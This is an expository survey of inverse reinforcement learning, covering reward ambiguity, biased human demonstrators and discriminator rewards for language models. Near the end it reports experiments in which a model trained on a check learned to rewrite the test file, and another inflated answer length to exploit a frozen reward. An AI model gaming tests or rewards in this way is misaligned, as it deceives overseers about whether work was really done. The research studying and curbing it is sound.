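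Another option is to watch the expert in more than one environment, which adds evidence to distinguish between rewards that look the same in a single environment. Skalse and colleagues proved that combining two sources of data always leaves less ambiguity than using either alone, provided neither already contains all the information in the other. They also note that most sources are ambiguous in similar ways if the environment stays fixed, so changing the environment is often more useful than collecting a new kind of data.

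Comparisons between short pieces of behaviour are an exception. Suppose a person says which of two pieces she prefers, and her mistakes become rarer as the difference in reward grows, following the same exponential rule as a Boltzmann-rational expert. With unlimited answers about every possible piece, including single steps, the researcher learns the whole reward except on moves that can't happen. Answers without mistakes would reveal less, because the error rate shows how strong a preference is. The result holds only if the errors follow the assumed rule exactly.

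The remaining option is to keep the whole set of rewards that fit and choose actions that do acceptably under all of them. In the training environment this is easy with a noisy expert, because every reward in the set ranks the policies in the same order. It can be impossible after the environment changes. After L and R are swapped in the small environment, the first reward in the table favours R by 0.9, the second favours L by 0.9 and the third favours L by 9.9. A machine that had kept only one of these rewards would act on it without detecting the disagreement, but one that had kept all three could detect it and let the expert choose. If she then picked R once, the odds of the first reward against the second would rise by a factor of about 2.5, and the third would be almost ruled out.

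## When the expert is a fallible person: objections and results, 2015 to 2026

The theorems about perfectly observed policies assume that the expert follows the researcher's behavioural model, but people don't. They forget things, plan only a few steps ahead, hold false beliefs and put off unpleasant tasks, all in regular patterns. Orsini and colleagues found that methods tuned on synthetic demonstrations can do badly on human ones, which suggests that this difference matters in practice. If a driver misses the same turn almost every evening, an algorithm that expects only random errors will infer that she prefers the other road.

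### Predicting a person without knowing what she wants

In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, Paul Christiano sets aside the practical obstacles to isolate this one. He imagines a computer with unlimited power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The computer must find "any reasonable approximation to what that human wants". Christiano thought that researchers had made very little headway on this in general, and that it was still very hard even when the person was making simple decisions in a toy world.

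A machine that follows even perfect predictions of a person can only do what she would have done. To do better, it needs a model of her mistakes that identifies which parts of her behaviour to discard. Two such models can predict her equally well and still lead the machine to act differently. Suppose a driver takes the main road on 80% of evenings and the back road on the rest. The machine will always take the main road if its error model treats the back road as a slip, but will always take the back road if the model treats the main road as a bad habit.

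The error models were simple, such as noise in the recordings or random choices that favour better actions. Christiano objected that people are not rational agents plus noise. Evolution shaped the many interacting processes behind their decisions, so a principled answer to what the brain optimises would probably be something like reproductive success, which nobody wants a machine to pursue. He also doubted that modelling how people depart from rationality would be easier than modelling their behaviour completely.

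A commenter on the AI Alignment Forum equates Christiano's problem with *ambitious value learning* given unlimited data and computing power. Ambitious value learning aims to capture what a person wants well enough for a very capable machine to pursue it in every area of their life. *Narrow value learning* aims to learn only the preferences that matter for a limited task. Christiano accepted that IRL works in narrow domains where people behave almost rationally. He thought it could handle driving from one place to another, but probably not designing a city or running a company.

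### Splitting behaviour into a reward and a planner

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) formalized this worry in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by a reward function R and a *planner* p, which maps a reward function to a policy and represents all of the person's skill and biases. The researcher knows the person's policy, pi = p(R), and wants to recover both p and R.

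For every policy and every reward function, some planner turns that reward into that policy, because a planner can return the same policy whatever reward it receives. Even perfect knowledge of the driver's behaviour therefore rules out no reward function unless the researcher assumes something about how the driver plans. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to David Hume's argument that we can't derive what ought to be from facts about what is.

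A planner that ignores its reward is absurd, but more plausible ones leave a similar ambiguity. At the driver's junction, suppose the log of her odds of taking the main road is

beta × (reward of main road - reward of back road) + h

where beta measures how consistently she acts on her preference and h is the pull of habit. If she takes the main road on 80% of evenings, the total must be 1.39. At least three quite different drivers fit:

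| Explanation | beta | Her preference for the main road | h | The road that serves her best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild liking, little noise | 1 | 1.39 | 0 | Main road |
| Strong liking, much noise | 0.1 | 13.9 | 0 | Main road, even with a toll worth 10 points |
| Liking for the back road, spoiled by habit | 1 | -1 | 2.39 | Back road |

Recording more evenings only makes the estimate of 1.39 more precise. A second environment helped when the expert followed a known model, but it may not help here. Suppose the driver moves house and, at a similar junction, takes the back road on 73% of evenings. This supports the habit explanation if habits take time to form and her tastes stayed the same. But someone could also claim that unfamiliar streets make her act against her wishes, and her behaviour alone can't refute this.

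A machine that can't rule out any reward function can't make itself safe by hedging either. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues about *regret*, the difference between the best possible return and the return a policy earns. For any policy, there is a reward function under which its regret is at least half of the largest regret possible.

### Why simplicity does not pick the right pair

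Scientists often have many theories that fit the same data, and they prefer simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann tested whether this would help. They measured the simplicity of a planner and reward by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs both, known as *Kolmogorov complexity*. Three degenerate pairs reproduce any policy exactly:

- a planner that always returns pi, with a reward of zero everywhere;
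- a planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else;
- a planner that takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with the same reward multiplied by -1.

No explanation of her behaviour can be much shorter than the degenerate pairs. The shortest program for a planner and reward that fit her behaviour can produce her policy, pi, by running the planner on the reward. A few more lines of code turn pi into one of the degenerate pairs. If those lines add c bits, each degenerate pair is within c bits of the shortest explanation.

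A similar trick reverses a person's values. The model multiplies her reward by -1, and the planner multiplies it by -1 again before planning, so the predicted behavior doesn't change. A driver who wants short journeys and plans competently is then described as one who wants long journeys but picks the routes that serve that goal worst. The two programs are almost the same length, so a preference for simplicity gives little reason to choose what she wants over its opposite.

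The strength of these results depends on c. The usual simplicity prior halves an explanation's probability for each extra bit, so a difference of ten bits changes the odds by a factor of about 1,000. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that any reasonable programming language can express these steps briefly, but they acknowledge that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable. Someone could design a language in which the right pair has the shortest program.

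They also conjecture that the right pair is substantially longer than the degenerate ones, because a pair matching human judgement would have to specify the size of every bias. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the influence seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Judgements of what counts as rational also differ between cultures and individuals, and people's answers about their own values can change with the order of the questions. A reasonable pair would therefore contain information about whoever made the judgement, as well as about the policy.

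People often agree when they infer someone's goals. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share *normative assumptions*, which are beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as approximately rational. They hope that a small set of these, combined with enough data, would be sufficient to infer a person's goals. Their theorem shows that a learner needs some such assumptions, but not how many.

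### Which errors leave the inferred reward sound

Most IRL algorithms already assume a great deal, because they start from a particular behavioural model. The practical question is how wrong that model can be. Skalse and Abate answered it for the three standard models, using two standards of success. The inferred reward can have the same optimal policies as the true one, or it can rank all policies in the same order, which is more demanding. Their results assume that the researcher knows the dynamics and the discount factor:

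| Assumed model | Errors that preserve the optimal policies | Errors that preserve the whole ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect optimality | None | None |
| Boltzmann-rational | Any, if the expert takes every action sometimes and the optimal ones most often | Only a wrong beta |
| Maximum causal entropy | No simple description | Only a wrong weight on entropy |

(The entries for perfect optimality leave aside a trivial exception with one state and two actions.)

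The optimality model treats the actions the expert takes as the complete set of best actions, so any deviation changes what the researcher infers. The Boltzmann model is less sensitive to deviations. Suppose the main, river and back roads are worth 2, 1 and 0 to the driver, and she takes them on 60%, 10% and 30% of evenings because she is used to the back road. The model correctly ranks the main road first, but it wrongly places the back road 1.10 points above the river road. A planner that fails to find the main road could therefore choose the back road over the river road.

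This tolerance fails when a bias is strong enough to make a worse action the most common one, as in the habit explanation above. The researcher can't tell from the log whether this has happened, because that would require knowing which action is best.

A researcher can go wrong even by confusing the two noisy models with each other. The driver in the earlier example chooses between one separate route and a fork that leads to two others. If the separate route is better by 0.1, then under the maximum causal entropy model she still heads for the fork 64% of the time, because it leaves her more options. A researcher who assumes that she is Boltzmann-rational with a beta of 1 infers that the fork is better by 0.59, and a machine that optimises this reward sends her there every time.

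### Small errors in the policy, the dynamics and the discount

Skalse and Abate proved that a nearly correct behavioural model guarantees a nearly correct reward only if rewards that are far apart always produce policies that are far apart. They then showed that no continuous behavioural model meets this condition when the gap between rewards is measured by STARC distance, which ignores the rewards' overall size.

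The problem arises with experts who are almost indifferent. With beta at 1, a driver who prefers the main road by 0.01 takes it on 50.25% of evenings, and one who prefers the back road by 0.01 takes the main road on 49.75%. Their rewards are opposites, at the maximum distance of 1, but their policies differ by half a percentage point. Skalse and Abate note that their proof relies on such rewards, and that a researcher could exclude them by setting a minimum size. An almost indifferent driver also loses almost nothing if the machine gets her preference wrong. The same percentages are more troubling if she prefers one road by a full point but chooses very inconsistently, with a beta of 0.01.

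Errors about the environment can distort the inferred reward even when the expert is not indifferent. If the researcher assumes even slightly wrong dynamics, none of the standard models can guarantee a STARC distance below 0.5 between the true and inferred rewards. The same holds for a slightly wrong discount factor, unless actions have no effect on the next state. Skalse and Abate describe rewards at that distance as nearly orthogonal, meaning they have almost nothing in common.

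The limit of 0.5 follows from the ambiguities in the previous section. Potential shaping cancels out only under one discount factor, and redistribution only under one set of dynamics. Under the dynamics the researcher wrongly assumes, two drivers who behave identically can therefore have rewards at a distance of about 1. The learner gets the same behaviour from both, so any reward it picks must be about 0.5 or more from at least one driver's true reward, even if it favours simple rewards.

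Errors in modelling the expert can be harmless for imitation. Suppose a researcher uses the wrong discount factor to infer a reward from a Boltzmann-rational driver, then plans with the same wrong factor on the same roads. The planner picks the action she took most often in each state, which was her best action, so the two errors cancel. They stop cancelling when someone corrects the discount factor or uses the reward in another environment, as value learning would require.

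A person's false beliefs have the same effect as wrong dynamics, because she plans using what she believes. Suppose the driver loses one point of reward per minute, the main road takes 20 minutes and the back road takes 19, but she believes the back road takes 21.4. With beta at 1, she takes the main road on 80% of evenings. A researcher who knows the true times but not her mistake will conclude that something else about the back road loses her 2.4 points, and a machine that optimizes this inferred reward will keep her on the slower road. In 2021, Luca Viano and colleagues proposed an IRL algorithm meant to be less sensitive to mismatched dynamics.

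### A person whose preferences reverse over time

The standard models also assume exponential discounting, the gamma^t weighting used so far. Studies of human choice suggest that *hyperbolic* discounting, with a weight of 1/(1 + k × t), fits people better. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, studied what researchers can infer about rewards from the behavior of such people.

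Their example is a gym membership. Buying it has a reward of -1, exercising -16, and enjoying the benefits afterwards 30. Going home has a reward of zero and ends the episode. With k at 1, the whole plan is worth -1 - 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 at the start, so the person wants to join and exercise. Once she has joined, exercising is worth -16 + 30/2 = -1, so she would rather go home. Exponential discounting is the only form of discounting that never produces such reversals.

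Her behaviour depends on how she deals with the reversal. A *resolute* person sticks to the original plan and exercises. A *naive* person joins, expecting to exercise, then goes home. A *sophisticated* person foresees that she would go home, so she doesn't join.

Suppose she is naive and makes Boltzmann-rational errors with beta at 1. She buys the membership 73% of the time, and once she has it, she exercises 27% of the time. If going home is worth zero, a researcher who assumes exponential discounting can explain these choices only by giving the purchase itself a reward of +1. The researcher therefore concludes that she likes owning gym memberships, although the true reward for buying one is -1.

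Using the right discount function in the model removes this particular mistake. Skalse and Abate proved that the noisy naive and sophisticated models then determine the reward up to their own versions of potential shaping. This result applies to *episodic* environments, which always end within a fixed number of steps.

But a designer who wants to help her overcome procrastination would keep her reward and replace her discounting with consistent discounting. The remaining ambiguity about her reward means this could produce the wrong policy. Skalse and Abate showed that in almost any episodic environment, every reward has a counterpart that produces the same behaviour but has different optimal policies under exponential discounting. The exception is when the exponential discount for the first step equals hers, which in this example would require a gamma of 0.5. For any discount function that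 isn't exponential, the problem still arises in some environments. The designer would also have to decide whether to serve the person who joined the gym or the one who wants to go home, since both have the same reward function.

### Experiments with biased demonstrators

Worst-case theorems can make a method look less useful than it is. In a 2021 study, Lawrence Chan, Andrew Critch and Anca Dragan ran IRL with many models of human error from behavioural psychology. According to Skalse and Abate, the three found that a wrong behavioural model can cause large errors in the inferred reward, but that the errors shrink as the model becomes more accurate. A partly correct model of human bias can therefore be useful, even though the theorems don't guarantee that it will be.

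Others have tried to learn the biases from data. Rohin Shah and colleagues (2019) learned the behavioural model and the reward in two separate steps, and concluded that the approach faces significant practical challenges. Armstrong and Mindermann describe related work that assumed either that the planner starts close to noisy rationality and adapts from there, or that it learns from training examples of planning. The first assumption makes the learner unlikely to conclude that the person gets everything backwards. Both assumptions supply information that, by Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, the person's behaviour can't provide.

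Rachel Freedman, Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan (2020) studied errors about which options a person is choosing from, and showed that some can be catastrophic for reward inference. Suppose the driver would like the river road but has never heard of it. Over 100 evenings, she takes the main road 80% of the time and never takes the river road. A researcher who assumes she knows about the river road, and uses the Boltzmann model with beta at 1, would infer that it is at least 4.4 points worse than the main road. After 10,000 such evenings, the figure rises to about 9, so more data strengthens the wrong conclusion.

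### Four ways to proceed anyway

Psychology could supply the assumptions missing from the data. Owain Evans and colleagues inferred people's preferences together with specific biases, including hyperbolic discounting and short-sighted planning. In *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues modelled people as planners who search a little, act and then plan again. This lets an observer infer a goal from actions that fail to achieve it. For example, if a driver looks only three junctions ahead, enters a dead end and turns back, an observer with this model needn't conclude that she wanted to visit the dead end.

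Researchers hope that a few well-tested facts about human planning will explain most mistakes. An experiment can show that habit influences a choice, but calling that influence a mistake takes a further judgement. Some try to avoid that judgement by treating biases as sensible uses of limited brainpower in the environment where people evolved. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that this would be extremely difficult in practice and would assume that people share evolution's goals.

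A machine could also use other evidence. The driver might say that she keeps meaning to take the back road, correct the car when it turns onto the main road, or choose the back road when asked to compare the two. If habit affects her turns but not her answers, the difference between them reveals it. People also reveal which choices they regret by paying to prevent them, for instance by hiring a trainer who charges for missed sessions. But all of these are behaviour too, and Christiano's table already contains everything she would say. The learner has to assume that she answers sincerely, understands the question and knows what she wants, or at least that her answers and actions contain different errors.

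The car could also stay uncertain, as the robot in cooperative IRL does. If it treats the three explanations in the habit table as equally likely, the main road has an average advantage of 4.8 points, so the car takes it. A question that revealed the truth for certain would be worth up to a third of a point, because one time in three it would gain the driver a point. The average is high mainly because the second explanation has large rewards, so the choice of reward scale matters as much as the probabilities.

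By contrast, a car that assumes its driver is Boltzmann-rational with beta at 1 becomes more confident with every trip. Even if her true preference is -1, after 10,000 evenings the car estimates it at 1.39 and calculates a typical error of 0.025, so it would have no reason to ask.

The most defensible reply is to learn a reward only for a narrow task. A reward for driving someone home doesn't have to capture what she values in life. In a familiar task where people usually choose well, the Boltzmann model recovers the right optimal policies despite considerable irregular noise, and the designers can check the result against measures such as arrival times and collisions. This still assumes that the task stays narrow and that the designers notice anything important the reward omits, such as the street where children play. It also gives up the original hope of guiding a machine through situations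 no person has faced.

### What a discriminator does with a mistake

A discriminator receives states and actions, with no label for which actions the person would regret. The three drivers in the habit table have the same distribution of turns and therefore the same density ratio against any given learner, so no divergence, reward formula or penalty can distinguish the drivers. AIRL subtracts the learner's contribution and recovers an advantage of 1.39 for the main road from all three drivers, including the one who would rather take the back road.

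The gym example shows how this can harm the person. By her initial preferences, joining and exercising is worth 1, going straight home is worth 0, and joining and then going home is worth -1. A perfect GAIL learner copies her noisy, naive behaviour and scores -0.34 on average. At convergence, AIRL's f(s,a) is the log of how often she takes each action, so it is highest for joining at the start and for going home once she has joined. A deterministic planner that maximises f always joins and then goes home, which scores -1.

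In the 2010 simulated hovering test, the demonstrator's errors were random, so a controller optimised for the inferred cost could avoid them. Here the error is systematic and is the more common choice, so the planner keeps it and drops the occasional gym visits that made the copy less harmful.

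## Discriminator rewards for language models, 2024 to 2026

Developers turn a raw language model into an assistant partly through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to imitate good written answers to prompts. From 2024 onwards, several groups asked whether they could also learn a reward from the same answers, as others had done with demonstrations for simulated robots. This matters more for value learning than teaching a simulated robot to run, because a good answer often depends on judgements about harm, usefulness and taste.

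### Text as a decision problem

Sun and van der Schaar (2024) describe text generation in reinforcement learning terms in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Demonstrations for LLM Alignment*. The state is the prompt plus everything the model has written so far, and the action is the next token, which is a word or part of a word. The dynamics append that token to the text. If the state is "The color of the sky" and the model picks "is", the next state is always "The color of the sky is". A special marker ends the episode. A demonstration is a written answer, and each of its tokens supplies one state-action pair.

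A robot has to practise to find out where its actions lead, but the dynamics of text generation are known and deterministic, so a language model's practice consists only of writing. Researchers who can't get more answers from the expert can still collect as many of the model's own answers as their computing budget allows.

In text generation, each token choice has a deterministic outcome, which removes one of AIRL's difficulties, but its transfer theorem still doesn't apply. The theorem requires a reward that depends only on the state. In text, the state contains every token chosen so far, so such a reward can still encode any preference about actions, and the restriction has no effect. The theorem also requires shared predecessors to link all the states, but each unfinished answer has exactly one predecessor, so only the alternatives for a single token are linked.

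### What fine-tuning already matches

A language model assigns a probability to a whole answer by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens:

log P(answer | prompt) = sum over tokens of log pi(token | prompt and text so far)

SFT raises the average of the right-hand side over the demonstrations, so it also raises the average of the left-hand side. The left-hand average equals minus KL(expert || learner), measured on whole answers, plus a constant that the learner can't change. Sun and van der Schaar derive this equivalence, and so does *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026). SFT is therefore both behavioural cloning and distribution matching. With unlimited demonstrations and a model flexible enough to represent the expert, it would produce a perfect copy, and a discriminator would add nothing.

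The direction of the divergence matters because real models don't copy the expert perfectly. Suppose an expert answers a question in one of two good ways, each half the time. One learner gives each good answer 45% of the time and writes nonsense the remaining 10%. Another gives the first good answer 90% of the time and the second the remaining 10%. KL(expert || learner) is 0.11 for the first learner and 0.51 for the second, so the SFT loss is lower for the learner that writes nonsense. This happens because the loss is averaged over only the expert's answers, which include no nonsense.

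When the training data includes the learner's own samples, a discriminator can give low scores to any nonsense in them. There is some evidence that this helps. In *Right in the Right Way*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on human stories and found that its own stories lost coherence and fell into repetitive loops. Training on a discriminator's reward kept the stories close to the human ones. A developer can also use the discriminator's scores after training to choose among several answers, or inspect them for clues about what the expert's answers have in common.

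### The problem of detecting the source

Sun and van der Schaar started from the reward log D - log(1 - D), applied to whole answers. They expected problems if a discriminator compared demonstrations directly with the learner's answers, because GPT-4 had written the demonstrations and the learners were much smaller models. A classifier can tell the two sets of answers apart by verb choice or formatting, and a learner that maximised the classifier's score would copy those features without becoming more helpful.

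To fix this, they removed the demonstrator from the comparison. They fine-tuned the learner on the demonstrations, then trained the discriminator to tell the fine-tuned model's answers from the original model's. The two models behave similarly in most ways, so the remaining differences should mostly reflect what the model learned from fine-tuning. But the ideal discriminator's logit would be the log of the ratio between the two models' probabilities, which anyone with both models can already calculate. Any advantage must come from how a trained classifier smooths and generalises that ratio.

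Sun and van der Schaar used the reward to pick the best of many answers from the fine-tuned model. GPT-4, as judge, preferred the picked answers to the model's ordinary ones in 68% of cases on a harmlessness task and 93% on a helpfulness task. A reward model trained on human preference labels did slightly better on helpfulness and worse on harmlessness. However, GPT-4 also wrote the demonstrations, so some of the success may come from the picked answers resembling GPT-4's own. Sun and van der Schaar avoided alternating between discriminator and learner because they considered it unstable and computationally demanding. In the same year, Wulfmeier and colleagues studied inverse reinforcement learning at scale as an alternative to likelihood training, in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

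### RARO: a critic that compares two answers

Models that reason before they answer pose a new problem for imitation, because the demonstrations usually contain only the final answers. The probability of an answer is a sum over every chain of reasoning that could lead to it, and there are far too many chains to add up. *Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) avoids the sum by learning a reward for answers and leaving the model to find reasoning that earns it.

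They begin with a learner that maximises reward minus beta times its KL divergence from a fixed reference model, usually the model before training. The best such learner follows

P(answer | question) = pi_ref(answer | question) × exp( r(answer, question) / beta ) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities for each question add up to one. This is the maximum entropy model with the reference model in place of pure randomness. Choosing r to make the demonstrations as probable as possible gives the familiar gradient:

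gradient = 1/beta × ( expert's average gradient of r - learner's average gradient of r )

All the methods described below train the learner with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several answers to the same question and makes those with above-average rewards more probable.

Cai and colleagues get the reward from a critic, a language model that reasons about an answer before judging it. In their first design, the critic received one answer and labelled it as the expert's or the learner's. The learner received a reward of 1 if the label was "expert" and 0 otherwise, so its average reward was D, the probability of an "expert" label. As the learner improved, the critic could only guess, and the rewards became random.

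The full method, RARO (Relativistic Adversarial Reasoning Optimization), shows the critic two answers to the same question, one from the expert and one from the learner. The critic either picks one as the expert's or declares a tie. In the best setting tested for mathematics, the critic receives 1 for a correct pick and 0.55 for a tie, so a tie gives it a higher expected reward whenever its chance of picking correctly is below 55%. The learner receives 1 if the critic picks its answer and 0.6 for a tie. Once the answers are equally good, the learner receives a steady 0.6 instead of a random 0 or 1.

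The same network generates answers and acts as the critic. The critic keeps training on a store of all past answers, including poor ones. This guards against the misleading scores that discriminators from late in training gave to poor behaviour in robot tasks.

Cai and colleagues tested RARO on Countdown, where the learner combines four integers to make 24; on DeepMath, a broad collection of mathematics problems; and on writing poems. The table gives the percentage of correct answers or, for poetry, the percentage of comparisons in which GPT-5 preferred the learner's poem to the expert's. Model sizes are in billions of parameters.

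| Task and model size | Before training | SFT | RARO | Training with an answer checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, 1.5 | 2.0 | 40.7 | 54.4 | 57.7 |
| DeepMath, 1.5 | 29.6 | 35.7 | 41.3 | 50.9 |
| DeepMath, 7 | 44.2 | 42.3 | 57.5 | 66.2 |
| Poetry, 7 | 1.2 | 5.9 | 25.0 | not applicable |

The best competing method without a checker rewarded reasoning that made the expert's answer more probable. It reached 49.3% on DeepMath with the largest model. On Countdown, the RARO model learned to propose a combination, check it and backtrack, which the SFT model did not do. RARO's accuracy rose from 33.1% to 61.3% as the token limit increased from 256 to 4,096, while SFT's stayed at 40.7%.

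The critic remained useful after training. When it chose among 16 answers from the smallest model in a knockout tournament, accuracy on DeepMath reached 53.6%, compared with 41.3% for a single answer. The learner wrote all 16 answers, so a critic that only recognised the expert's style would have had little basis for choosing among them.

### Learned rewards for reasoning steps

Some datasets record the expert's reasoning. In *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025) used such data to train a discriminator that scores individual tokens, a method they call R-AIRL ("reasoning adversarial inverse reinforcement learning"). The reward is log D - log(1 - D), as in AIRL, but D doesn't contain the learner's probabilities, so the method doesn't separate the expert's contribution to the reward from the learner's.

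The larger change is in how the texts are labelled. Fanconi and colleagues were concerned that a discriminator would learn style if every expert text counted as positive and every learner text as negative, so they also labelled a learner's text positive when its final answer matched the expert's. The negatives were the learner's other texts and copies of the expert's reasoning with errors added, such as a changed number or a plus sign turned into a minus. A discriminator trained this way estimates something closer to the odds that the reasoning is sound, rather than the density ratio between expert and learner.

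The discriminator scored only the last token in one version of the method, every fifteenth token in another, and every token in a third. In seven of nine combinations of model and dataset, the best of the three versions beat SFT. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with human-written solutions, Qwen2.5-7B answered 70.1% correctly after SFT, 85.8% after training with the last-token reward, and 38.4% after training with a reward on every token. Fanconi and colleagues attribute the last result to the critic's mistakes, which add more noise when every token carries a reward.

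The paper describes the method as needing no external verifier. Nobody supplies a separate answer key, but when the expert's answers are correct, agreement with them serves as one. In an ablation with a smaller model on GSM8K, accuracy was 56% with agreement labels and 31% without them. The correlation between the reward and correctness was 0.18 without agreement labels, 0.47 with them, and 0.54 when the corrupted solutions were also added.

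The token scores can also indicate where an argument goes wrong. Fanconi and colleagues took correct solutions, inserted one error into each, and looked for the sharpest drop in reward. With the best model and a score on every token, this drop fell within one token of the error 65.8% of the time, about 54 percentage points above chance. The inserted errors were changed numbers and swapped operators, the same kinds the discriminator had trained on, so the test is weaker evidence about other kinds of error.

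### PARED: eight features and a length shortcut

Wiliński and colleagues dealt with superficial cues by limiting the discriminator's input. Their method, PARED (Projected Alignment Reward Estimated from Demonstrations), reduces each answer to eight numbers. Two are scores for helpfulness and harmlessness from another model, Gemma 3 27B, five describe the answer's mix of topics, and one is its length. The discriminator is a logistic regression on these numbers, their squares and their pairwise products. The reward, log D, is given once per answer, which avoids the incentive to end an episode early that log D creates when given at every step.

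This is close to Abbeel and Ng's feature matching. The discriminator's best output is 0.5 for every input exactly when the expert and learner have the same average for each feature, square and product. Anything the eight numbers leave out can't affect the reward.

GPT-5.1 wrote the 4,000 demonstrations, with instructions to answer adults in half of them and children in the other half. The prompts came from a public Anthropic dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness. Each audience had its own discriminator. On held-out answers, the discriminator for adults had an 83% chance of scoring a random demonstration higher than a random answer by GPT-OSS-20B, and the one for children had a 91% chance. These correspond to areas under the curve (AUC) of 0.83 and 0.91.

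Wiliński and colleagues then used the reward to pick the best of 16 answers by GPT-OSS-20B. Excluding ties, the judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, preferred the picked answer to a random alternative in 58.2% of comparisons. The figure was 62.7% for children and 54.1% for adults, and the adult figure is within the margin of error of 50%.

Training on the reward had a larger effect. The table shows how often the judge preferred the trained version of a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, to the original. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Here the preferred answers are the demonstrations and the rejected ones are the model's own. The "evaluator scores" method uses the average of Gemma's two scores as the reward and does not use the demonstrations.

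| Further training | Starting from the original model | Starting from the SFT model |
|---|---|---|
| None | not applicable | 79.0% |
| DPO | 46.9% | 82.0% |
| Evaluator scores | 72.4% | 73.8% |
| PARED | 72.1% | 85.8% |

When training started from the original model, PARED did no better than the Gemma evaluator's scores alone. After SFT, it did much better than those scores, which suggests that the demonstrations helped it weigh the features. But on a second model, Gemma 3 4B, PARED reached 61.8% after SFT, while the evaluator's scores alone reached 75.9%. How much the demonstrations add to the evaluator's scores therefore depends on the model being trained.

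A reward built from a few named features is easy to exploit, but its weights make the exploit easy to find. In one experiment, Wiliński and colleagues fitted the discriminator once, froze it and used it as the reward to train the SFT model. The average answer grew from 574 tokens to 1,480, although the demonstrations averaged 532. Answers grew because the adult discriminator rewarded length, with a weight of 2.57 on length (in units of 2,048 tokens) and 2.75 on its square. Ignoring interactions with other features, growth from 574 to 1,480 tokens adds 2.36 to the logit, which multiplies the odds of "expert" by more than ten.

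By the end, the AUC had fallen to 0.076, so the discriminator nearly always rated the learner's answers above the expert's. The judge preferred this model to the original in only 58.1% of comparisons, down from 79.0% before the extra training. Refitting the discriminator during training, as PARED normally does, kept answers near 648 tokens. Removing length from the features also worked, and the frozen reward then reached 83.7%.

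### VARL: correctness times resemblance

Many tasks have a partial check. Unit tests show whether a program works, but they don't measure how easily a colleague could read it. Damani and colleagues combine such a check with a discriminator in VARL (Verifiable and Adversarial Reinforcement Learning):

reward = (1 if the answer passes the check, otherwise 0) × D

Damani and colleagues multiply the test result by D, the discriminator's score for how human a program looks. A program that fails its tests gets zero reward, and among those that pass, the more human-looking ones get more. Multiplying also removes the need to choose a weight between correctness and human likeness. They use D instead of log D because D is always positive and bounded. With log D, passing the tests would lower the reward from zero to a negative number.

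In the bug-fixing experiment, the discriminator trained on 22,000 human-written fixes for faulty Python programs. VARL raised the share of programs that passed all their tests from 50% to 65%, and its edits were about as small as the human ones. Training on the tests alone also raised accuracy, but the model rewrote programs from scratch despite instructions not to.

For stories, the "check" was another language model's judgment of whether the story was better than a human one. VARL raised the win rate against human stories from 2% to 22%, according to a stronger judge not used in training. Training on the first judge alone scored slightly higher, but more than half of those stories had an ominous tone, compared with a tenth of the human ones. VARL's stories stayed much more varied. The discriminator compared short descriptions of plot, style and tone. When it received the full stories instead,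 it relied heavily on length, and the learner's stories swung between long and short during training.

The third task was deliberately flawed: the model had to solve an arithmetic puzzle in one file but could also edit the file that tested its solution. When trained on the check alone, the model soon learned to rewrite the test. With VARL, true accuracy rose from 20% to 60% and cheating ended at 1%. A KL penalty towards the SFT model, the usual way to keep a learner close to demonstrated behaviour, left cheating above 96% at every strength Damani and colleagues tried.

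The density ratio helps explain part of this result. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote the demonstrations, and 10% of them cheat. If the learner cheats 90% of the time, an ideal discriminator outputs 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9) = 0.1 for cheating and 0.9 for honest solutions, so honest solutions get nine times the reward. But if the learner cheats only 1% of the time, the output for cheating is 0.1/(0.1 + 0.01) = 0.91, and the reward should push the learner back up towards 10%. The learner instead stayed at 1%, which is better than faithful imitation but isn't explained by the theory. It may have stopped trying to cheat, or the real discriminator may have treated cheating as a sign of the learner's work, however rare it was.

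### What the rewards capture

Damani and colleagues also trained models on the discriminator's output alone. In bug fixing, the edits became small and local, like the human ones, but the programs passed no more tests than before. On the puzzle with the flawed check, the model rarely cheated and hardly improved at arithmetic. If every human fix works, an ideal discriminator would score every broken program zero, because the expert never writes one. The trained discriminator didn't detect that difference. Detecting a bug requires working out what the program does, while the size of an edit is visible in the text.

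PARED's results fit the same pattern. Its discriminator separated GPT-5.1's answers from GPT-OSS-20B's well, but selection requires comparing answers from the same model. Wiliński and colleagues found little variety among the 16 candidates and suggest this as a reason for the modest gain. That is plausible, but another possible reason is that a feature can distinguish two models' answers without distinguishing one model's good answers from its bad ones.

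RARO is the strongest evidence that a discriminator's reward can carry more than style, because it improved correctness on two kinds of mathematics without an answer checker. Its ablations suggest that this depends on the critic reasoning before its verdict and comparing answers in pairs. On DeepMath with the smallest model, accuracy fell from 41.3% to 35.9% without the reasoning, and to 36.9% when the critic judged single answers. SFT alone gave 35.7%, so either change removed nearly all of RARO's advantage, within a margin of about two points. VARL's discriminator judges one answer at a time and outputs a probability without reasoning first, which would account for the different results. However, the studies used different tasks and models, so this isn't a controlled comparison.

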